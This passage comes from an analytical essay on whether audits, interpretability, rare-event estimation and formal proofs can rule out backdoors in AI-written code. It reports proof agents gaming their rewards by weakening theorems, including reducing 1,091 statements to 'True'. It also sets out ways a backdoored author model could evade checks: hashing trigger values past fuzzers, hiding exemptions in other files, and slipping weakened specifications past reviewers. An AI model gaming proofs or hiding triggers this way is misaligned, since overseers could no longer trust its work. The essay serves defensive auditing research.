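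Sampling can still limit how often something happens. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage game had about 2,100 transcripts. If an audit of 2,100 transcripts finds no cases of the behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 0.14%. A model at that limit would still misbehave about 1,400 times in a million sessions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require three million clean transcripts.

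Even the 0.14% limit holds only if the transcripts are independent and the reader recognises every case. In that game, about 700 instructions produced about three transcripts each. If the three from each instruction were nearly identical, the auditor would in effect have 700 samples and a limit of 0.43%. If the reader catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles.

The hardest condition to meet is that real use resembles the test. A million clean orders with random account numbers show that free shipping occurs in fewer than about three in a million such orders. That bound is useless here because the customer who holds account 4471920385 will order with that number, not a random one. Similarly, an author model that adds the branch only in one courier's repository will have a rate of zero in an audit that never mentions couriers, and perhaps close to 100% once the company starts working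 for that courier.

### Updating on a clean scan

The company could instead ask how likely it is that the model has a backdoor at all. Let *d* be the share of backdoored models that a tool flags, and *f* the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, after a clean result,

odds after = odds before × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers among strings the model has memorised, detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms, so its detection rate *d* is 0.878 and its false-alarm rate *f* is 0. If the prior probability of a backdoor is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A clean result multiplies those odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), or 0.122, which lowers the probability to 1.3%.

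That would be very useful, but 0.878 may be the wrong figure for the company's model. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned nearly all of those 41 models themselves, and the detection rate varied even among them. The scanner detected only four of the six models built on Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

The scanner might do much worse on other backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues tried its basic idea by having their Harry Potter model write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor. Because the scanner depends on strings that recur across many outputs, it would probably have missed this backdoor.

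The value of a clean scan therefore depends heavily on the detection rate. These figures all start from a prior of 10% and assume no false alarms:

| Share of such backdoors the scanner catches | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 36 in 41 | 1.3% |
| 4 in 6 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 5.3% |
| None | 10% |

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. With only 13 clean models in the test, it could be as high as 21%, by the formula for clean samples. That would raise the chance of hidden behaviour after a clean result only from 1.3% to 1.7%. It matters much more for an alarm, because at a false-alarm rate of 21% and a prior of 10%, only about a third of alarms would be right.

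The scanner's alarms come with a candidate trigger. Anyone can put that string into a prompt and see what the model does, so a false alarm takes some time to rule out but need not mislead anybody. A clean scan gives the auditor no such string to test. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one component of a wider defence.

Alarms are a bigger problem for a tool that gives only a verdict. Zeng and colleagues' detector for tampered weights flagged 91.4% of the altered models, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. If a model-sharing site used it to screen 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 had tampered weights, it would flag about 91 of the 100 tampered models and about 9,690 of the 99,900 others. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

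Its clean results look far better, because only about one in 10,500 of the models that pass will have been tampered with. But before running the detector, the site already put the chance for any model at one in 1,000. Much of the reassurance comes from how rare tampering was to begin with, and the site may only be guessing at that rate.

### Accounting for every feature

To claim more than this, an auditor needs an argument based on how the model works. One old hope, sometimes called enumerative safety, is to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is objectionable.

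Nobody is close to doing this for a model that writes commercial code. In one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million features still left up to a third of the variance unexplained.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asks how an auditor would know when to stop: "How much of the model do you need to understand? 90%? 99%? 99.99%?" A reader commenting on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* replied that 99.9% would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood and discard the rest without inspecting it. Another reader agreed in principle but thought existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they describe.

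Another reply raised a problem that would remain even at 99.9%. The exact strengths of the named features in a reconstruction could carry unwanted information, and many individually understandable parts could combine into a whole that makes no sense.

For `shipping_price`, the main difficulty seems to be combinations of concepts. "This is the courier's repository" and "this account is exempt from charges" are ordinary concepts that a model needs for honest work, and the backdoor is the connection between them. A dictionary of 34 million features contains nearly 600 trillion pairs, and a trigger might need three or four conditions at once. An auditor could therefore give every feature an accurate and harmless name and still miss the backdoor.

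### Estimating the probability of a rare output

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is working on a method that would not require a person to understand the model at all. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem. Given a model *M*, a precisely specified distribution *D* of inputs, and a test *C* that equals 1 when an output is bad, the task is to estimate

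Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], with *x* drawn from *D*,

when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling. Ten thousand samples can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both will almost certainly give a count of zero.

They tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of a given type, such as Python tokens ending in a colon, and the "bad" output was a particular next token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method compute equivalent to only 65,536 runs.

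One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more likely, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely and that input produces the target, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. This works well when the model's gradients lead towards the target. But the method has to find at least one input that produces the target, so it will fail on a backdoor whose trigger is hard to find.

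The other approach extrapolates from activations and needs no such input. In the main version, researchers record the model's final activation on each input and split it into two parts, **a**, which lies along a direction that favours the target token, and **b**, which is everything else. They then combine every **a** with every **b**, which turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial activations, and count how many of these would produce the target. Suppose the target needs a value of **a** that occurs once in 20,000 inputs and a value of **b** that is just as rare. About ten of the artificial activations would have both, although a real run almost never would.

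The weakness of extrapolation is that it treats **a** and **b** as independent. It gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might work when the search for an input fails, which is the auditor's situation.

Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) studied the same problem, again with small transformers, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns zero, while the extrapolation method tends to overestimate. At each stage, their own method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates new ones near them. If one in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

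When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor should probably prefer overestimates, since an estimate of zero would lead them to clear a backdoored model.

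The most impressive result so far uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies networks made only of layers of neurons, without attention. Its method starts from the distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer transforms the distribution's *cumulants*. The lowest cumulants are the means, variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, the method needs computation proportional to *n*/ε² to reach a small enough error ε, while sampling needs *n*²/ε².

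Another experiment tested the method on rare events in networks of width 256. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695, or roughly one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always return zero for events that rare. The method outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

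However, these networks had random, untrained weights, so they had no learned behaviour to hide. At eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions also did worse than sampling at this width. Wu and colleagues expect that analysing trained or maliciously chosen networks would require access to the training history or to how the adversary chose the weights. An outside auditor rarely has the training history, and a saboteur is unlikely to reveal how they chose the weights.

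Even a perfect estimator would need the right distribution of inputs. For random account numbers, the true probability of triggering the free-account branch is one in ten billion. The company would have to distinguish that from zero and recognise that one customer can trigger the branch at will. For 100-token prompts, an estimate could prove that no trigger exists only if it were accurate to about one part in 10⁴⁷⁰.

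### Proofs about small models

A proof could cover every input without testing each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explores whether an explanation of a model can make such a proof short enough to be practical. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers convert an explanation *E* of a model with weights θ into a program *V*(θ, *E*), which computes a guaranteed lower limit on the model's accuracy. A bad explanation leads to a weak guarantee, or to a proof that takes as long as testing every input, but not to a false guarantee.

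The test case was a transformer that outputs the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, and running the model on all of them is already a proof. Understanding the model can shorten the proof. For example, if the model's attention favours larger numbers, much of the proof can compare numbers two at a time, and there are only 4,096 ordered pairs. The experiments gave preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs and that more faithful explanations lead to tighter limits.

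The models had one layer, with attention but no neurons, and the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies. The main obstacle to going further is what they call compounding structureless errors. Any explanation leaves small discrepancies with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. If there are 1,000 discrepancies of up to 0.01 each, the worst case is a total error of 10, while the total would be about 0.3 if their signs were random. In a deep network, the worst-case error soon becomes so large that the proof guarantees nothing.

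The paper suggests that researchers might settle for guarantees about the typical case, which is close to what the Alignment Research Center is trying to provide. That seems reasonable for unintentional mistakes but is riskier for backdoors, because an attacker may have arranged for the discrepancies to add up on one particular input.

A lower bound on average accuracy also doesn't rule out a backdoor unless the bound is 100%. Accuracy of 99.99% on 17 million inputs still allows about 1,700 failures, any one of which could be a backdoor.

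### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These methods might improve, but for some backdoors there is a mathematical reason to expect every practical test to fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company could secretly charge applicants to tell them which minor digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved. If the bank checks the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, it will find nothing wrong.

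The definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier *h*, with a malicious one, which returns a classifier *h*′ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a small change to any input and so flip the decision of *h*′. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*,

|Pr[*T*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial.

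Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient auditor limited to querying the model can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Unlike with the fuzzy triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues found, obtaining some inputs altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't let the auditor make another.

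For auditors who also have the weights and the training data, the result covers only two simple types of model, a classifier trained on random Fourier features (randomly generated wave-like functions of the input) and a network with one hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data but controls the supposedly random numbers that go into training. The proof for Fourier features assumes that continuous learning with errors (continuous LWE) is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the one-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

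If the assumptions hold, no efficient method can detect every backdoor in these settings, however good interpretability becomes. In particular, a company that can only send prompts to an untrusted developer's model can't rule out a backdoor by testing.

The theorem applies to a classifier fitted to random features. Training a transformer is very different, so the theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights of a modern language model. The theorem also concerns a malicious trainer, so it gives no reason to think that a disposition the model picked up by accident would be undetectable.

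It also does not rule out defences that work without detection. A client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this suits a client who is only renting computing power, but is much harder to arrange when the trainer also supplies the expertise. Adding random noise to inputs can neutralise a backdoor if the client knows how large the secret changes are. A little further training may not help, because backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

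An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that would be too hard for such a defender to learn.

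Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

This result is reassuring for a defender who has already discovered a backdoor. If the parcel company found a few hundred fraudulent orders, it could probably work out the rule behind them. The result is much less helpful after a clean audit, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and an auditor who found nothing has none. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the result does not cover attackers who control the training randomness or write the weights directly.

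### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

All of this depends on certain problems being hard, and AI systems attacked several such problems this year. Keyfactor, a security company, reports that the designers of HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a signature standard, withdrew it after an AI-led attack that Anthropic published in July. The assumption about digital signatures still seems safe, because the theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, and some schemes rely on hash functions instead of lattices.

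Recent results give reason to re-examine the lattice assumption. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that two structured lattice problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. The new algorithm is apparently too slow to be practical, even on a large quantum computer, and Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it does not break lattice-based cryptography.

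The theorem relies on a different problem, continuous LWE, which lacks the algebraic structure of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The evidence for its hardness comes from lattices in general. The theorem also concerns tests that run in polynomial time on ordinary computers, whereas the new algorithm needs a quantum computer and takes *quasi-polynomial* time, in which the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 1,000, *n*³ is a billion, while *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰.

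Two other claims this year could have mattered. In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation ChatGPT wrote with the cryptographer prompting it, builds on that work to attack lattice problems in less than exponential time, under stated conditions. The attack would still be slower than polynomial time, and the document contains no claim that it is practical. Daniel Simon's summer draft was potentially more serious because it described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography generally. Keyfactor lists that claim as refuted, though Simon has since revised the paper.

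None of these lattice results concerns planted clique. So no publicly known result has broken the theorem's assumptions, though they have less margin than cryptographers would have expected in January. Some uncertainty remains because the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems in early December to move faster to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the warning concerned weaknesses separate from those in the four papers. If those separate weaknesses affect lattices in general, the proof for Fourier features could lose its basis.

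Even that would not make a clean audit more convincing. It would remove a proof that no efficient detector exists for one simple type of model, but somebody would still have to build a detector that works on the models people use.

### Nanda's argument

Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one, because a deceptive model can produce the outputs its testers want, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda accepts the criticism of relying on outputs but argues that people who make it don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Nanda considers superposition, errors in the tools and the difficulty of proving a negative to be problems just as deep.

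Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without a breakthrough, Nanda does not expect any method to provide this for systems far more capable than people. Nanda is not very confident in this forecast, and allows that large numbers of AI researchers might change this outlook.

*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." When AI agents equipped with an NLA played the 2025 auditing game, they found the hidden objective at most 15% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clean result from a tool with a 15% detection rate lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to only 8.6%. A tool that caught 99.9% of deceptive models would lower it to about 0.01%.

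The argument is therefore mainly about whether anyone can build such a tool, but also about whether they could know they had succeeded. By the formula used for clean samples, showing that a tool misses fewer than one in 1,000 deceptive models would take about 3,000 successful detections in a row, and AuditBench has 56 models. The 3,000 models would also have to resemble ones that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception, and researchers have no such collection. The difficulty of testing a tool seems a stronger reason for pessimism than the current state of any particular tool.

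Others expect more from interpretability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that people can find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trial. He suggests that if people could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". Saying that all jailbreaks are blocked would be a claim about every input, and no method for establishing such a claim has yet worked on a model that anyone would use to write code.

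One commenter on Nanda's post makes a better case for interpretability, arguing that a safe model and a dangerous one could give identical results on every test, in which case only their internals could distinguish them. The difference matters only if the models would behave differently on some input that nobody has tested. A backdoor that activates only on a particular trigger fits this case, since it must be present in the weights even if it never shows up in a transcript.

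Another reader suspects that asking a model about its goals works better in research than it will in practice, because companies train commercial models to seem friendly much more carefully than researchers train their model organisms. If so, the strong results for black-box tools on AuditBench may be too optimistic, and white-box tools could do better by comparison on real models.

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, hopes for a mathematical way to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. Henry quotes Christiano as giving this a 5% or 10% chance of succeeding "in a game-changing way", but still considering it probably the most promising option for the effort involved. Christiano is more hopeful than Nanda, who says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that neither interpretability nor anything else is likely to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.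 Under either view, a company that has to decide this year whether to ship its code would have to do so without such a guarantee.

Nanda still wants auditors to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect defences that fail in different ways. Suppose the parcel company has two tools that each miss half of all backdoors, and both give a clean result. If their misses are independent, a 10% suspicion that the code contains a backdoor falls to 2.7%. If both tools miss the same backdoors, it falls only to 5.3%, the same as with one tool.

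## Checking and proving properties of the code itself

The parcel company can find out what `shipping_price` does without understanding the model that wrote it. The model has billions of weights and accepts any text, while the function has four lines and three inputs, and anyone with a copy can run it or reason about it. Showing that the function has no hidden behaviour would not show the same for the model, but the function sets the prices customers pay.

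### What each kind of check can establish

If the function passes the company's twelve sample orders, it prices those twelve correctly, but even testing it on a million random orders would almost certainly miss the free account.

*Fuzzing* automates the search for unusual inputs. A fuzzer runs a program on an input, records which branches the program took, and keeps any input that reached new code to modify further. Many fuzzers also record the constants that the program compares with its inputs. Such a fuzzer would find 4471920385 in the comparison, try it as an account number, and probably reach the hidden branch within seconds. But it would report nothing, because fuzzers mostly detect crashes and memory errors, and a price of 0.00 is neither. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes this as a general problem with *logic bugs*, where software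 breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. The company could supply the missing rule by making the program crash whenever a price is zero. An author could respond by storing only a cryptographic hash of the account number, so that the fuzzer would have no digits to copy.

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. A scanner such as CodeQL would not flag the function. The company could add a rule that flags any comparison between a customer's account and a fixed number, but the rule would miss the version that keeps the number in a list called `BILLING_EXEMPT` in another file. Some analyses instead trace data through the program. They would report that `account` can affect the price in both versions, but they would report the same about a legitimate exemption for the returns depot.

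A reviewer model would probably flag the free shipping for one account. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best, so the company may not need a more elaborate method. But a reviewer's approval doesn't prove that the code is safe, and its miss rate is unknown, whether the approval comes from the model's answer or from a probe on its activations.

Only a formal proof covers every order. To get one, the company has to write down exactly what the function should do.

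### Where the proof fails

Lean is a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, with prices in cents, the function and the rule it should obey look like this:

```lean
def price (w : Nat) (z : Zone) (a : String) : Nat :=
  if a = "4471920385" then 0 else base z + perKg z * w

theorem follows_tariff (w : Nat) (z : Zone) (a : String) :
    price w z a = base z + perKg z * w
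```

The theorem is a *specification*: for every weight, zone and account, the price equals the base fee plus the rate per kilogram. It allows no exceptions for particular accounts. The `if` splits the proof into two cases. When the account is anything other than 4471920385, the goal is

base z + perKg z · w = base z + perKg z · w,

which is true at once. When the account is 4471920385, the goal is

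0 = base z + perKg z · w,

which is false for any zone with a base fee. The proof can't get past this case, and the case contains the trigger. Nobody had to guess the account number or suspect that there was one. The guest bug would fail in the same way, with the empty string in place of the number. If someone deletes the branch, the proof takes one line.

The company doesn't have to trust whoever writes the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and ignores comments, summaries and the author's reasons. *Prediction* (2025), a post on Martin Kleppmann's website, points out that a model's hallucinations do no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The company could even let a model that had planted the free account write the proof, because a sound checker would not accept a proof of a false theorem.

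The author must not control the theorem, though. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) freeze the file through the theorem statement, so their agents can change only the proof. They also reject proofs that use unapproved assumptions or `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The checker can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a kind of flaw that can cause it to accept a false theorem, and recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code.

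### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can take any program whatsoever and always decide correctly whether it has that behaviour. The parcel company's function shows why:

```python
def shipping_price(weight_kg, zone, account):
    mystery()
    if account == "4471920385":
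        return 0.00
    return BASE[zone] + PER_KG[zone] * weight_kg
```

Here `mystery()` stands for any program. If it eventually finishes, one customer ships for free, but if it runs forever, the function never returns a price and no one ships for free. A tool that could always determine whether some customer ships for free could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

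The theorem only rules out a single procedure that succeeds on every program. It doesn't mean that nobody can prove software correct, as people often assume. Particular programs can still have easy proofs, as the two cases above show. The theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know" but is always right when it answers "yes".

Because the company is ordering the model-written program rather than receiving an arbitrary one, it can also refuse any function that its tools can't verify and ask the author model for a simpler version. A maximum prompt length makes the number of possible prompts to the author model finite, so Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle to proving things about that model either, but there are still far too many prompts to check.

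### Ruling out a class of triggers

The company may not have a complete tariff to prove. It could instead require that the account number never affects the price:

∀ *w*, *z*, *a*, *a*′: price(*w*, *z*, *a*) = price(*w*, *z*, *a*′).

This is *non-interference*, the property that an output does not depend on a given input. Security researchers use it to show that a program does not leak a secret. Here it rules out every trigger based on the account number, including a list of accounts, a hash, or a rule that favours numbers whose digits add up to 40. Testing one order at a time can't reveal a violation, because a violation is a difference in output between two orders that are identical except for the account.

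The easiest way to get non-interference is to leave `account` out of the function's inputs. A function that receives only a weight and a zone can't favour a customer unless it looks up the account elsewhere, such as in a global variable or a file.

Real businesses do have exceptions. If the returns depot ships for free, the company can allow the price to depend on the account only through an approved list:

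exempt(*a*) = exempt(*a*′) → price(*w*, *z*, *a*) = price(*w*, *z*, *a*′).

People then have to read the list, which is much shorter than the code. The property would need another adjustment for the version of `shipping_price` that rejects malformed account numbers, since an error message is also an output that depends on the account. The company could limit the property to valid numbers.

Non-interference can't exclude triggers in inputs that should affect the price. An author could make parcels of exactly 13.37 kg free for every account, and the code would still satisfy non-interference. Proving the full tariff theorem would exclude this, and so would proving the weaker rule that a heavier parcel never costs less than a lighter one to the same zone.

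### What models can now prove

Until recently, proving ordinary software correct took too much work to be practical. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with a proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires. It has about 8,700 lines of C (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026), so roughly 435 lines were verified per person-year. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

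Models have made proofs much easier to produce. Many researchers measure progress in Lean, Dafny and Verus. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus adds specifications to Rust. Both use automatic solvers for many of the proof steps. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models wrote code along with a proof of it, and succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates are a poor measure of how much harder one language is than another, because benchmarks in different languages usually contain different tasks. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, addressed this by setting the same 77 algorithms in all three languages.

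The table shows how results on five benchmarks have changed. The DafnyBench results come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and the VeruSAGE-Bench results come from *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026). The VERINA and NTP4VC results come from Ganguly and colleagues, and the VeriContest results come from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

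| Benchmark | Language | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 68% | 89% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Verus | over 80% | 93.9% |
| VERINA | Lean | 4.9% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | Lean | 3% | 99.5% |
| VeriContest | Verus, then Lean | 13.95% | 100% |

Part of the improvement comes from easier conditions. The 13.95% on VeriContest is GPT-5.5's score with one attempt per problem in Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the problems into Lean and gave agents running Claude Opus 5.5 up to three hours and 40 official checks for each theorem. The agents proved all 1,325 theorems, at a median cost of $1.20. The later VERINA and NTP4VC scores also count refutations, in which the agent proves that the code breaks its specification. Refutations are useful to an auditor, because a refutation is the right result for the free-account function.

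The same tools still fail on harder tasks. Ganguly and colleagues translated Rust solutions to programming puzzles into Lean and had a model write specifications for them. Their system proved 52.7% of a sample within 30 minutes each. Silva and colleagues point out that VeruSAGE-Bench gives agents the *lemmas*, the intermediate results that a long proof rests on. When they removed these step by step, GPT-6 Sol could still prove 52 of 60 targets with no lemmas. But it reliably solved only 35% of all the steps, because its failures were concentrated in the targets with the longest chains of lemmas. So proving a whole billing system correct may not be easy for current models, even though proving `shipping_price` correct is.

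Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest effort on existing software, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in proofs totalling 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The project turned each library's existing fuzzing program into a theorem that it does not crash on any input under 64 MB, and Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, according to Lim and colleagues. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard.

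A theorem about crashes is much weaker than seL4's. The free-account function would satisfy it perfectly, since it returns 0.00 without crashing.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ported a stronger result, the correctness proof of the C compiler CompCert, to the proof system Lean. The proof shows that the assembly code CompCert produces preserves the meaning of the source. One expert directing parallel agents rebuilt CompCert's core in Lean in about six weeks, starting from 149,038 lines in another proof system, Rocq. The first version of CompCert had taken about three person-years. The agents had an easier task because they could follow a finished proof, but the expert gave technical direction in only three of 1,071 interactions.

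Most model-written code still comes with no proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks and that nobody was formally verifying.

### Gaps in the specification

A proof that a test program never crashes can be correct and still miss a bug in the library being tested. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The fuzzing program reads only once, and a proof that it never crashes is valid. But the library checks each request against the stream's total length instead of what remains, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues have built test programs for 29 libraries. These programs are meant to cover every legal sequence of calls, though proofs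 about them will be harder.

People also write wrong specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the Lean benchmark CLEVER and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's developers accepted every finding.

Models make similar mistakes, and their rewards may encourage them. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded when a proof succeeds can weaken the theorem instead of fixing the code. They give an example in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and Lean will accept a proof of the claim. In the CompCert port, the code compiled without errors, but the first audit found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove.

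A dishonest author could use the same trick on the parcel company:

∀ *w*, *z*, *a*: billable(*a*) → price(*w*, *z*, *a*) = base(*z*) + perKg(*z*) · *w*.

The free-account function satisfies this reasonable-looking theorem if `billable`, which is defined in another file, is false for 4471920385. Someone other than the model that wrote the code therefore has to read the theorem and every definition it uses.

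A specification can also be accurate but leave out something everyone took for granted. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the database passed its tests. Lorica also describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that copies files without shrinking them would also satisfy it.

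### Gaps between the proof and the running program

The Lean definition of `price` is a rewrite of the Python function, so the proof holds for the Python only if the rewrite is faithful. Models can't yet write faithful versions reliably on their own. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd's implementation of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's implementation. Automatic translators, such as those that turn Rust into Lean, are safer because fixing one translation rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it.

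The theorem also covers only the returned price. The running function could return the right price and also send the customer's address to another server, or take slightly longer for one account so that an outsider could recognise that account. To rule out such behaviour, the company needs a model of the machine that includes network traffic and time. The company also has to either include every library the function calls in the proof or trust the libraries it leaves out.

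A compiler can also turn correct source code into a program that does something else, which is called a *miscompilation*. Thompson's altered compiler did this deliberately. For *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), a paper about miscompilations, researchers had an agent take known bugs in the compiler toolkit LLVM and write Rust programs that trigger them.

*Diverse double-compiling*, a technique that David A. Wheeler developed, is the best-known reply to Thompson. The company has its compiler's source and wants to know whether the binary matches it:

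1. It compiles the source with an unrelated compiler, which gives a binary *X*. The instructions in *X* differ from those in the company's own compiler, but *X* should behave as the source requires.
2. It compiles the same source with *X*, which gives *Y*.
3. It compiles the same source with its own compiler and compares the result with *Y*, bit by bit.

If both compilers are honest and always produce the same output from the same input, the two binaries are identical. Thompson's compiler would have added its alterations in the last step, so the comparison would expose it, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same backdoor. A match does not show that the source is harmless, but people can read the source.

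A verified compiler helps with accidental errors, but some tools must still be trusted. The proof for CompCert4Lean does not cover the parser, assembler or linker. Wang and colleagues also have to trust the Lean and C compilers used to build CompCert4Lean, so Thompson's attack could still enter there. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving properties of the finished RISC-V machine code. Their proofs do not cover copies of the library compiled for other processors.

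Fuzzing is still useful after code has been verified. Keel, a verified checker that runs inside the Linux kernel, never crashed or leaked memory when its developers ran it on about 64 million altered inputs. *Keel* (2026) explains that fuzzing can't add to a proof but does test what the proof assumes, such as how the compiled program behaves in real memory.

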